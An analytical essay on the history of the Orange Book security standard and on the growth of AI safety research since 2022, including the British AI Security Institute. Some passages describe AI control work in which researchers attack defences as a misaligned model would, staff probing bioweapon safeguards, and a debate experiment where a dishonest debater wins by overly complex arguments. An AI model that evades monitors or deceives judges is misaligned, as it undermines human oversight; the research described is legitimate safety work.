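Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading automated theorem provers, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" in 1985. They argued that a verified design gives no reason to trust a program until somebody shows that the program implements it. They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another independently wrote and checked the specification.

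Peter Neumann of SRI, a research institute in California, defended design proof. He argued that proving everything from the hardware up would take so long that the manufacturer would be several versions ahead by the end, and that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He saw proof mainly as a way to find flaws, and thought design flaws were the most worth finding early.

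The experience of one contractor, the System Development Corporation, supports both sides. On early projects such as Autodin II, a secure military network, its programmers and mathematicians worked separately. The code diverged from the specification, and the mathematicians ended up deriving their formal description from the finished code, so it could hardly reveal faults in the design. For Blacker, a later set of devices for protecting a defence network, the company taught the programmers the formal notation and had the mathematicians check the design documents and the code. They found problems early, and Blacker received an A1 rating in 1991. Design proof was evidently much more useful when the people doing it also read the code than when it was a separate exercise.

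### What the standard did to research

The military became a powerful customer for formal verification, then a rather academic branch of computer science. In 1980 Walker called verification the Pentagon programme's "single primary technology development activity". Government agencies had funded verification work at SRI since the early 1970s, and that work had used Boyer and Moore's theorem prover. The centre eventually endorsed three sets of verification tools, from SRI, the System Development Corporation and the University of Texas. Companies seeking an A1 rating had to use one of them.

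Endorsement had drawbacks. The centre used Multics, so the developers of each endorsed tool had to convert it to run on that system, just as other computer users were moving to stand-alone machines. The tools also became subject to export controls, which restricted who could see or use them. Walker, whose own programme had led to this, complained that the centre "burned up everybody's energy on the conversions to Multics" without advancing the technology. The tools needed improvement, since those used on SCOMP were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so SCOMP's verifiers did much of the analysis by hand.

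According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, design proof was no more common in practice by the mid-1990s than ten years earlier, and proof of code had not followed, though people had expected it to. The conversions and export rules can explain only part of this. Verification was also extremely laborious, and few customers wanted to pay for it. Some of the expertise was used elsewhere, as verification of safety-critical systems began to overtake security work.

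The standard also influenced what researchers thought they had to prove. The strongest complaint came from McLean at the Naval Research Laboratory. *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985) showed that a theorem of the same form holds for an obviously insecure model. Taking up a challenge from Schaefer, McLean reversed the rule on writing so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and the theorem could still be proved. It was so general that it gave no reason to believe in any particular definition of security, yet colleagues now expected everyone who proposed a definition to prove a version of it. McLean thought that the field "has lost track of what needs to be done".

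Some government agencies had warned the centre that making the criteria official would stifle research and experimentation. The history of the text suggests that the warning had some merit. The drafters learned a great deal from the first evaluations, but after August 1983 they stopped correcting the faults they found because their managers feared that reopening the wording would delay the criteria's adoption as a military standard. Schaefer describes defending criteria known to be flawed as a "bitter pill".

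The centre dealt with ambiguities by issuing interpretations, which evaluators treated like case law. Each took weeks to years, and they almost always added requirements, a process known as "criteria creep". Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the book asked for very little at those levels. Manufacturers hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers. The centre also published books that applied the criteria to networks and databases. Schaefer and several colleagues had argued against this, saying that researchers knew much less about securing networks and databases than about securing single computers.

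### Problems with the model

Even a perfect proof could only show that a system obeyed the Bell–LaPadula rules, and designers soon found that a useful system had to break them. For example, the program that sends documents to printers has to read top-secret files, so the second rule bars it from writing to the queue for an unclassified printer. Designers solved this by making the program a "trusted subject", exempt from the rule on writing down. They then had to show separately that each exempt program would never mix up security levels, which added to the software that needed proof.

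Information could also leak through covert channels, without any program breaking the access rules. Suppose a top-secret program and an unclassified one can both read the same unclassified file. Most systems prevent a program from changing a file while another is reading it. The top-secret program can signal a 1 by opening the file and a 0 by leaving it closed, and the unclassified program can receive the message by repeatedly trying to write to the file. Other covert channels use the timing of events. Removing them all would have required programs to share almost nothing, which would have made systems much slower, so designers settled for limiting how fast the channels could carry information.

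In June 1986 McLean circulated a more damaging example, called System Z. *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) set it out in full. System Z starts in a secure state. When anyone asks for access to a file, its only response is to lower every user and every file to the lowest level and grant the request. Nobody reads up or writes down, because only one level is left. The system therefore satisfies the model's definition of security, even though it gives everyone access to every file.

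Some defenders replied that the model implicitly forbids changing the level of a file in use, a condition called tranquility. McLean answered that the 1976 version of the model does not contain this condition, and that one of its own example rules violates it. Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, instead argued that the model was an abstraction, like Newton's theory of gravity. It covered three chosen properties and was not meant to capture everything that people mean by security. A designer who did not want System Z's behaviour could rule it out by adding tranquility.

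Bell's reply is fair as advice to a designer who knows what is missing. It is less reassuring to someone buying an A1-certified product, who would naturally take a proof of security to mean more than agreement with three properties.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI had proposed another definition in 1982, called noninterference. It ignores files and levels of access and asks only what users can observe. If H is a group of users with high clearances and L a group with low ones, the system is secure when

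what L sees after all commands = what L sees after the same commands with H's removed.

This definition covers many covert channels automatically, because any signal from H would change what L sees. Honeywell first used it on a real system in a project called LOCK. Critics objected that the definition worsened the conflict between security and usefulness by ruling out still more of what people wanted computers to do.

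### The evaluation record

Lipner lists the evaluations that the centre completed between 1984 and 1998. The table divides them at the end of 1990.

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 56 | 76 |

The centre had expected the important work to happen at B2 and above, but only 15 of the 76 evaluations were in those classes. The number of distinct products was even smaller, because manufacturers often submitted new versions of old ones. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or higher.

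High-security systems had few buyers. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that aiming for A1 instead of B3 would expand the market by at most 5 percent, so the company gave up formal proof. Government departments would ask for strong security when they invited bids, then waive the requirement to buy something cheaper and more modern. Schaefer could not persuade the centre's own director or most of its office chiefs to use any of the products the centre had approved.

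Digital Equipment, a major manufacturer, conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype running in 1984. The kernel had almost 50,000 statements, and its builders believed it could earn an A1 rating. Full tests with customers began in late 1989. By then the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive beside newer ones, the kernel did not support Ethernet, and customers were moving from shared computers to workstations. Export controls would have hindered sales even to close allies. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, judged that cancelling it was better business than selling it at a loss.

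Lipner therefore has a personal stake in the view that nobody wanted these systems, but Honeywell's sales also support it. Technical change explains much of the weak demand too. The Orange Book addressed the problem of sharing one expensive computer, which was shrinking as computers became cheap. The Anderson panel had predicted in 1972 that mainframes would one day be practically free and that each user could then have a separate machine, though it expected people to keep sharing data.

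The government responded by setting a lower target. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems within five years, and the centre promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". This created demand for products that manufacturers could make by modifying what they already sold. Completed evaluations rose from an average of about three a year before 1991 to seven a year afterwards, although 46 of the 76 came after 1992, with a peak of 17 in 1994. It became hard for government buyers to find a commercial operating system without a C2 rating. But the rating sometimes applied only under unusual conditions. In 1996, the rating for Microsoft's Windows NT was valid only for computers that had no network connection and had their floppy drives disabled.

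### What it achieved

By the time the centre stopped using the Orange Book, most major operating systems had the features that C2 required, including individual logins, records of activity and controls that let users decide who may open their files. These features are common today. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway, and we have no comparable group of companies outside the government's influence to check against. Multics and some mainframe products already had such features before 1983, and networks would have made them more useful to everyone. The standard probably brought them into other products sooner.

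The gains for the field itself are clearer. In the 1970s only a few dozen people, who knew one another, were interested in computer security. In July 1979 the Pentagon began a series of meetings for officials, academics and manufacturers' engineers, which grew into a national conference and ran until 2000. Most manufacturers appointed staff to work on security. The Orange Book gave these people common terms, such as "trusted computing base" for all the parts of a system on which its security depends, although they often disagreed about how to apply them. An online forum on the meaning of the criteria collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000.

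Lipner nevertheless concludes that the standard did more harm than good, because it drew researchers into unproductive lines of work such as mandatory controls and formal models of them. Schaefer disagrees, arguing that manufacturers would not have built secure systems without a published standard to aim for, and that the commercial products that later took over the market were much less secure than Multics had been. The two accounts of what happened are compatible. Mandatory controls suited a real military problem, but the government required them for every high grade before finding out whether enough customers would tolerate them.

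### The Common Criteria

Only American manufacturers could use the centre's evaluation service, so other governments set up their own. European countries developed a separate standard that graded a product's functions and its assurance independently, so a simple device could earn a high assurance grade. Companies selling on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. Governments began to negotiate a joint system in the early 1990s, and in 1999 they signed the Common Criteria, which replaced both standards and largely followed the European approach. By about 2015, seventeen countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

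Schaefer dislikes the flexibility of the new system because buyers have to compare a huge number of slightly different sets of requirements. The evaluations changed less at first, and examiners still asked for extensive design documents and issued frequent interpretations.

In the late 1990s an industry grew up around finding flaws in commercial software, and according to Lipner, evaluated products turned out to resist attack no better than others. Lipner cites only a 2008 conference talk for this, and popular products probably attracted both more evaluations and more attackers. The finding is also weak evidence about systems like SCOMP, because most evaluated products were at the lower levels and had no security kernel. But it was a serious problem for the evaluations that governments were paying for.

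By 2005, some of the national bodies that run the Common Criteria were questioning its effectiveness. They eventually concluded that detailed examinations based on design documents brought no benefit, and began to specify a product's security features narrowly and list the tests that would show whether they worked. In 2014 the American body announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Tests of narrowly specified features are cheaper and easier to repeat, but a system can pass every test its examiners thought of and still have a flaw, which is why Schell had asked for proofs.

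## AI safety since 2022 in grants, papers and people

Several people have tried to count the grants, papers and researchers in AI safety. The field is still growing, so its records are less complete than those of the Orange Book evaluations, which Lipner could count after the last one had ended.

The broadest record is a public dataset, compiled in 2026, of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026. Each entry records one event, such as a grant, a new organisation or an important paper, with its date, topic, source and any sum of money. The compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, so a rise in the number of events may only reflect more searching. The grants and a separate count of papers are more informative than the event total.

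### Did governments overtake philanthropy?

The dataset records about $764 million in grants and public budgets. Philanthropists gave about $415 million of this, governments $339 million and companies $9 million. Nearly all the government money dates from 2023 or later, and the compiler concluded that governments overtook philanthropy around then.

The recorded sums narrowly support this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $101 million from 2023 to 2025. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave about $46 million in 2023 and about $50 million in 2024, and announced a $40 million call for technical proposals in 2025. Together these amounts come to $237 million. Smaller donors gave $76 million over the whole period. Even if all of that fell after 2022, philanthropy would total $313 million, somewhat less than the governments' $339 million.

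However, the government figures are mostly announced budgets. Canada's $36.5 million covers five years and Australia's $19.7 million covers four, so actual government spending by mid-2026 may have been no higher than philanthropic spending. It is safer to conclude that government funding rose from almost nothing to roughly the level of philanthropic funding in about three years. Britain alone accounts for $233 million, over two-thirds of the government total. Much of the public money pays for governments' own staff, while donors mostly support people outside government. The dataset excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which is probably large.

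Announced budgets distort the figures for individual topics more seriously. In the dataset, funding for evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, rose from nothing before 2024 to $96.7 million. About $76 million of that is for government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union, mostly their general budgets. The compiler assigned all of it to evaluations, although these bodies also do other work. Only about $21 million is in specific grants: $10 million from the foundation Schmidt Sciences, $9.2 million from a fund run by an industry association, and $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy. The British institute also tests models, but the compiler put its money under "field-building". The $96.7 million is therefore a poor measure of how much money went into developing better tests.

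### How many papers?

The compiler also ran one combined search of a large preprint server, where researchers post papers before publication, and counted each safety paper once. The count rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. AI research as a whole also grew, so this count alone doesn't show how much safety's share of it changed. To estimate that share, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did the same for 69,290 papers at ten conferences, including some on language processing and on ethics.

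| Year | Safety papers in the preprint search | Safety papers at three conferences | Share at three conferences | Share at ten conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 351 | 31 | 0.7% | – |
| 2022 | 427 | 48 | 1.0% | – |
| 2023 | 890 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

In 2026 safety's share reached 8.3 percent at the two of the three conferences that had already published their lists. Both conference counts show the share nearly tripling between 2023 and 2024, but they are not independent, because Silva's ten conferences include the same three, and both counts used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and defined safety narrowly.

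Broader definitions of AI safety give much larger totals. *AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, lists 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, or 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The count of three conferences found 585 over the same years. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also used a broad definition that covers robustness and verification. Silva compared their classifications with those of Silva's own model for papers that appear in both studies. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, the model classified only 27 percent as safety and put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. The two classifications matched for 81 percent of the ethics papers.

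Relabelling other work as safety research could also have inflated the growth. All these counts rely heavily on titles and abstracts, which are the easiest parts of a paper to rewrite to suit a new fashion. Silva used a model to try to screen out papers that mention safety only in passing, and checked the results with a second model. The two models gave the same answer on 85 percent of papers, but because most papers passed the screen, their answers would often have matched by chance. A human reviewer sided with Silva's original model in 29 of 34 disputed cases. Relabelling probably explains some of the increase, but it would have to be extremely common to explain a share that rose more than tenfold.

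### Which topics grew

A topic can grow very fast without taking up a larger share of its field. In the preprint data, papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, rose 9.5-fold, from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Safety papers as a whole rose 10.9-fold. The compiler used different searches for the two counts, so dividing one by the other would not give interpretability's true share of the field, but the growth rates don't suggest that its share rose.

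The conference counts seem to conflict on interpretability. Silva found that interpretability and closely related work fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, but *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that interpretability became the largest topic in 2023, overtaking adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model). Different definitions explain much of this. Silva counted robustness in narrow image-recognition systems as reliability research rather than safety research, which left only 34 safety papers in 2020, about 19 of them on interpretability. By 2025 there were more than 400 such papers, but other topics had grown even faster.

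Those other topics mostly involve attacking or restraining language models. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its faults, was rare before chatbots became popular. Red-teaming, defences, robustness and related work together rose from 18 to 60 percent of Silva's safety papers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew fastest. A broad search for it and similar methods found 25 preprints from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Safety researchers helped to develop the method, but companies adopted it because it also made chatbots more useful. Many of its current users would not describe their work as safety research.

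The dangers that most concern governments are nearly absent from the conferences. Silva found 11 papers out of 2,182 on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a weapon. Only one paper dealt mainly with biological risk. The three-conference count, which also covers 2026, includes 55 papers on capability evaluations and 3 mainly on biological risk. Government institutes and companies publish much of this work in technical reports, which neither count includes. Conference papers are therefore a poor guide to what governments have paid for, though a good one to what academics study.

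### Companies and universities

Company research has shifted in a direction that might seem surprising for firms with hundreds of millions of users. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Social Science Research Council, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. A keyword search and a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and the model sorted these into eight topics.

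Companies increasingly concentrated their work on alignment and on testing models before release. They published less on problems that appear once people use a model, and left research on ethics and bias largely to universities. Only 4 percent of their generative AI papers dealt with subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or false answers. Just six papers, with credit divided among co-authors, were about how models influence people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

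The move towards alignment and testing is clearer than the move away from deployment. Strauss and colleagues' charts show that companies gave little attention to problems after release throughout the period, so that attention could not have fallen much. The share at universities was only slightly higher, at 6 percent. The keyword search for these subjects would also miss papers that used other words.

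Published papers are a weak measure of company research. Google DeepMind's output in the sample fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and the study cites reports that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. A company can also study its users' conversations closely and publish nothing. Outsiders then learn little more than if the research had not been done, and universities can't easily do it themselves because companies rarely share those records.

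Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts possible catastrophes ahead of everyday harms. Both explanations are plausible, but the study measures what researchers published and does not test why they published it. Testing before release also became more useful to companies once governments began to ask for it, and the study cannot separate this influence from the others.

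### Who works on safety

In September 2025, a researcher estimated from a count of organisations that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same researcher's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The table adds up the technical entries for a few topics. It includes METR and Apollo Research, non-profits that test models, and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

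| Topic | Approximate staff, 2025 | Largest employers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 120 | Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29) |
| Evaluations | 100 | British AI institute (50), METR (31), Apollo Research (19) |
| Safety of language models | 80 | OpenAI (15) |
| Agent foundations | 8 | Dovetail Research (5) |

About 200 more worked at organisations with mixed programmes, including Google DeepMind. The division by topic is rough because each organisation appears under only one topic. All 40 people counted at Anthropic, for example, appear under interpretability, although the company also does a great deal of other safety research.

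The totals are almost certainly too low. They cover people at organisations known for AI safety, and leave out many university researchers who work on it without using the label. A member of one Berkeley centre put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 in the count. Chinese groups are largely missing. One organisation appears twice, which is a smaller error in the other direction.

The growth since 2022 is also smaller than a comparison of the two estimates suggests. The researcher later found organisations that the first count had missed, and many of them had existed for years. By the revised figures, technical staff grew 21 percent a year, from about 350 in 2022 to 620 in 2025. The number of safety preprints rose ninefold over the same three years. Specialists may have become more productive, but they are unlikely to have written five times as many papers each.

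Most of the new papers apparently came from researchers in ordinary machine-learning groups. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the full text of the papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them in 5 of 9 papers in 2019 but only 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed roughly a tenth of the links to organisations, far too few to change the result.

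This seems similar to the rapid move into COVID-19 research in 2020, and the pivot penalty suggests that the newcomers' papers might be weak. The penalty may be milder here, because someone who already trains language models has less to learn before testing whether they are safe. None of the counts measures quality, so this is a guess.

### Why the field grew

More capable models best explain the timing of the growth. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports that safety publications had been rising since 2016 and attributes this partly to the spread of deep learning. After ChatGPT, any computer scientist could experiment on a fluent model that sometimes misbehaved. Preprints on safety doubled in 2023, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* also found an unusually large jump that year. Britain did not announce its institute until late October, and the United States followed on 1 November. Papers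 for the first of the three big 2024 conferences were due by late September 2023, so some of the 2024 increase also came too early for the institutes to have funded it.

The types of research that expanded most, red-teaming and alignment training, also fit this explanation because both need a working language model. Research grew in countries with quite different politics, too. By ETO's broad definition, the annual number of articles rose 365 percent in China and 66 percent in the United States between 2019 and 2024.

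Capable models made companies want safety research as well. A chatbot that insults customers or explains how to make a bomb is bad for business, so companies needed ways to train and test it. Their influence is large relative to the number of papers they publish. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities included. But companies do not want all kinds of alignment research equally. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded an alignment team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power ten months earlier.

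Philanthropy is a weaker explanation for the surge in papers. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety fell from about $82 million in 2021 to $46 million in 2023, while the number of preprints more than doubled. In the full-text search, only 120 of about 2,300 papers (5 percent) mentioned Open Philanthropy, though this was far more than for any other philanthropic funder. Interpretability grew quickly with only about $1 million in recorded grants, mainly because Anthropic and university groups had other funding.

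However, grants can take years to produce papers, and donors also paid to train people. MATS, a largely donor-funded fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation. Donors probably did more to prepare a small group of specialists than to cause the surge in papers from outside that group. Some of these specialists later joined companies and government institutes.

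The number of AI safety papers doubled in the year after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, so the loss of its charitable fund was evidently not decisive for research as a whole. The fund had spoken of giving about $160 million, but the dataset includes only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants from it, all from 2022, and some recipients had to return money. The loss may have badly affected individual organisations, and it made government money look more important when that arrived. Researchers would have to follow the fund's former grantees to find out whether they moved to companies and government institutes.

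Political attention itself probably had some influence in 2023, before much public money was available. The open letter and the extinction statement made safety more prominent, and researchers may have responded as they did to the pandemic. But ChatGPT's rapid growth and GPT-4's release came in the same months, so the counts cannot separate the effect of political attention from the effect of these products.

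### What followed government action

Several changes that look like responses to political attention began before it. Donors' spending on AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions should deal with AI, rose from $1.5 million in 2020 to $10.3 million in 2022, although ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. It reached $18.4 million in 2023. Interpretability research was already growing by 2021. Independent evaluation of dangerous capabilities also began before the AI safety institutes existed. The group that became METR started work in 2022 and tested GPT-4 before its release.

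Governments added public jobs and large budgets. Half the evaluation specialists in the 2025 headcount worked at the British institute, which did not exist three years earlier. In the same headcount, 50 people worked on AI safety at the European Union's AI Office, founded in 2024. Britain's Alignment Project was one of the new sources of funding for outside researchers. Government bodies accounted for 24 percent of the recorded events from 2024 to mid-2026 and none before 2014, though these percentages are rough because the searching was uneven.

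The evidence so far suggests that governments strengthened evaluation, especially outside universities, but did not start the general growth in safety papers. Their effect on academic research may still increase, since many of the grants date from 2024 or later.

### What lost ground

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal rational agent would reason and make decisions, was central to early alignment research. Silva found that its share of safety papers at the ten conferences fell from 17.6 percent in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. The share fell because other safety research grew, while the number of agent foundations papers went from 6 of 34 to about 8. Agent foundations researchers also publish much of their work outside these conferences.

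The loss of people and institutions in agent foundations was more serious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had led the subject since the 2000s, turned from technical research to public communication and policy in 2024. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed the same year. Work on the subject had already declined after 2021, as donors and researchers became convinced that dangerous AI would come from large neural networks, which they could study directly. Governments therefore did not cause the decline, but they preferred testing existing models, which did little to help agent foundations.

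Research on fairness and other ethical questions has grown, but safety overtook ethics in 2025. Silva counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025. Ethics papers remained 5 to 7 percent of all papers at the ten conferences, and about 40 percent of them concerned fairness throughout. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), which uses a different definition, found that papers on responsible AI at leading conferences rose by 29 percent, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. At machine-learning and language conferences in 2025, safety made up 6.4 percent of papers and ethics 4.2 percent.

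Attention to fairness fell more inside companies, Strauss and colleagues found. Developers also seem less interested in reporting on fairness than on general ability. Almost all leading developers publish results on tests of general ability, but few do so for tests of fairness and similar qualities, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026).

Silva argues that political and financial support for AI safety has drawn attention away from harms that people already suffer, especially racism. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. This is partly a matter of definition, since social bias is normally classed as ethics rather than safety. But Silva found that only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Only about 1 percent of safety papers included studies of people.

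These figures show that the new safety research covers few of the questions that fairness researchers ask. They do not show that it displaced ethics research, because the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled and their share of the total held up. Few researchers seem to have switched fields, either. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, although half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. Ethics research might have grown even faster if companies and governments had supported it as much as safety research, especially since far more people were using AI by 2025.

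## The British AI institute and its fund for alignment research

In the dataset of AI safety events, no government has announced more money than Britain's. A single body does much of the work, and it had four names in its first two years. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce and compared it to the group that had bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines. The taskforce's first job was to help Britain build and adopt large AI models as well as to make them safe.

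The emphasis soon moved to safety. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly called for a slower race to build very powerful AI, became chair in June. By September the body had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November Sunak made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute.

A Labour government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said its work would not change. But the government also said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. These statements are not entirely consistent, which is a reason to compare what the institute did under each name.

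### What the new name changed

Geoffrey Irving joined the institute in April 2024 after leading safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that most of the institute's technical work at that time consisted of testing models for worrying capabilities and testing the safeguards meant to contain them. Irving mainly studied safety cases for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting.

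| Subject | As the AI Safety Institute | As the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Most of the technical work in early 2024 | Still a large part of the work |
| Loss of control | Research on safety cases | Research and grants on control and alignment |
| Effects on society | Launched grants on risks to infrastructure and other systems | Grants on "societal resilience"; a study of AI persuasion in *Science* |
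| Crime | No dedicated team | A team shared with the Home Office |
| Bias | Among the first published findings | No longer a focus |

The subjects of the institute's grants changed little when it was renamed. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the institute launched Systemic Safety Grants under its old name and gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study how AI might disrupt hospitals, financial markets and transport. Nineteen days after the renaming, it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with the same maximum grant. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* presented the fund as a programme for national security, public confidence and wider use of AI. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the fund's priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, and a safety researcher could have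 submitted much the same proposal in 2024.

When the name changed, the government ruled out bias as a focus, although the institute had reported racially biased pictures from an image generator among its first results early in 2024. The institute also gained a crime team. Both changes fit the word "security", but neither affected most of the research. Alignment, which sounds less like security than almost anything else on the list, received far more money after the name change than before it. The AI Security Institute still used the old word in October 2026, when its website described its purpose as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

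### Why some risks suit a government better than others

Irving became the institute's chief scientist and left in 2026. The farewell essay *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026) explains the institute's work by the kind of risk it dealt with. Risks range from those already present to those that have yet to appear, and the further a risk is from appearing, the harder it is to test a defence against it.

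The easiest case is a person who uses a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. AI companies broadly agree on how this could happen, and they have built safeguards to stop their models from helping. The institute's staff can therefore attack those safeguards and tell the company how they got through. The result concerns a product in use, the company can fix the fault, and a minister can understand why it matters.

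Loss of control is harder to study, because experts disagree about how likely it is and what it would look like. The institute began to study AI control, which means preventing harm from a model even if the model is trying to cause it. No developer had such defences in place at the time, so one team of researchers built a defence and another attacked it as a misaligned model might. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that check what their models have done, so researchers can now test defences that are in use.

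Irving calls alignment "subtler still", and an example from an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, shows why. One proposal for supervising very capable models is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that honest arguments will usually win. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested this with people instead of models. The debaters argued about the answer to a physics problem that the judge had not seen. Barnes found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, but the dishonest debater could still win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find its flaw. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the judge had no reason to believe this.

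Irving says that nobody has a good solution to this problem. Testing today's models won't settle it, because their accuracy drops sharply after a few rounds of debate, whereas a much more capable model could presumably continue for hours. A government can find out in weeks whether a company's bioweapon safeguards work, but if it funds research on debate, it may learn that a method not yet relied on would fail for a system that doesn't exist yet.

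In 2003 the US Department of Homeland Security faced a similar choice and put nearly all its cybersecurity research money into short-term work. The British institute funded long-term work as well. Irving's essay suggests that officials gave the researchers more freedom as their results proved useful, so the institute's tests may have helped it to fund theory.

Irving also changed position on where safety research should happen. On leaving DeepMind, Irving expected to give up technical research for policy advice, believing that most of the important work needed a company's models and computing power. "This was a bad take!" Irving writes of that belief in the 2026 essay. Some research does need full access to the newest models, but Irving now thinks that company teams came to see this research as the important part, and that habit and groupthink kept them within a narrow range of strategies.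 Independent groups might find the strategies that work. In Irving's account, some of the institute's research was valuable because a government did it, such as its advice on the wording of the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Other research was valuable simply because the researchers were good and did not work for an AI company.

Irving wrote this while preparing to start an independent research organisation, so the judgement is hardly neutral. But it fits Strauss and colleagues' finding that companies concentrated on a few kinds of safety research.

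### The Alignment Project

The institute's main attempt to support outside alignment research began on 30 July 2025. The Alignment Project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing time and advice from the institute's staff. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions for applicants:

- How can people prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even if the systems attempt them?
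- How can people design AI systems that do not attempt such actions in the first place?

The first question is about control and the second is about alignment. Only the phrase about collective security reflects the institute's new name, and it excludes very little, because any harm serious enough to worry an alignment researcher would endanger collective security.

Ministers described the research in a third way. When they announced the grants in February 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to the adoption of AI and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". The UK government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, connects the research with higher productivity and faster medical scans. Officials did some of the relabelling that scientists usually do themselves, while the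 funding call used terms that a specialist would recognise.

The fund started with just over £15 million, a large sum for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the new fund at roughly $20 million and Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at about $12 million. Further donors brought the fund's total to £27 million by February 2026.

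Part of the £27 million came from the companies whose products the research is about. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed, and that Amazon's cloud business provided £5 million in computing credits. If the credits count towards the total, OpenAI and Amazon supplied almost 40 percent of it. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said its money would not influence the choice of projects. The institute ran the selection, so direct interference seems unlikely. A company could more easily influence later rounds by deciding whether to contribute again.

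### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects in eight countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At most 7.5 percent of applicants succeeded. The share was nearly the same in the American Cyber Trust programme of 2004, where reviewers found many more good proposals than the programme could fund.

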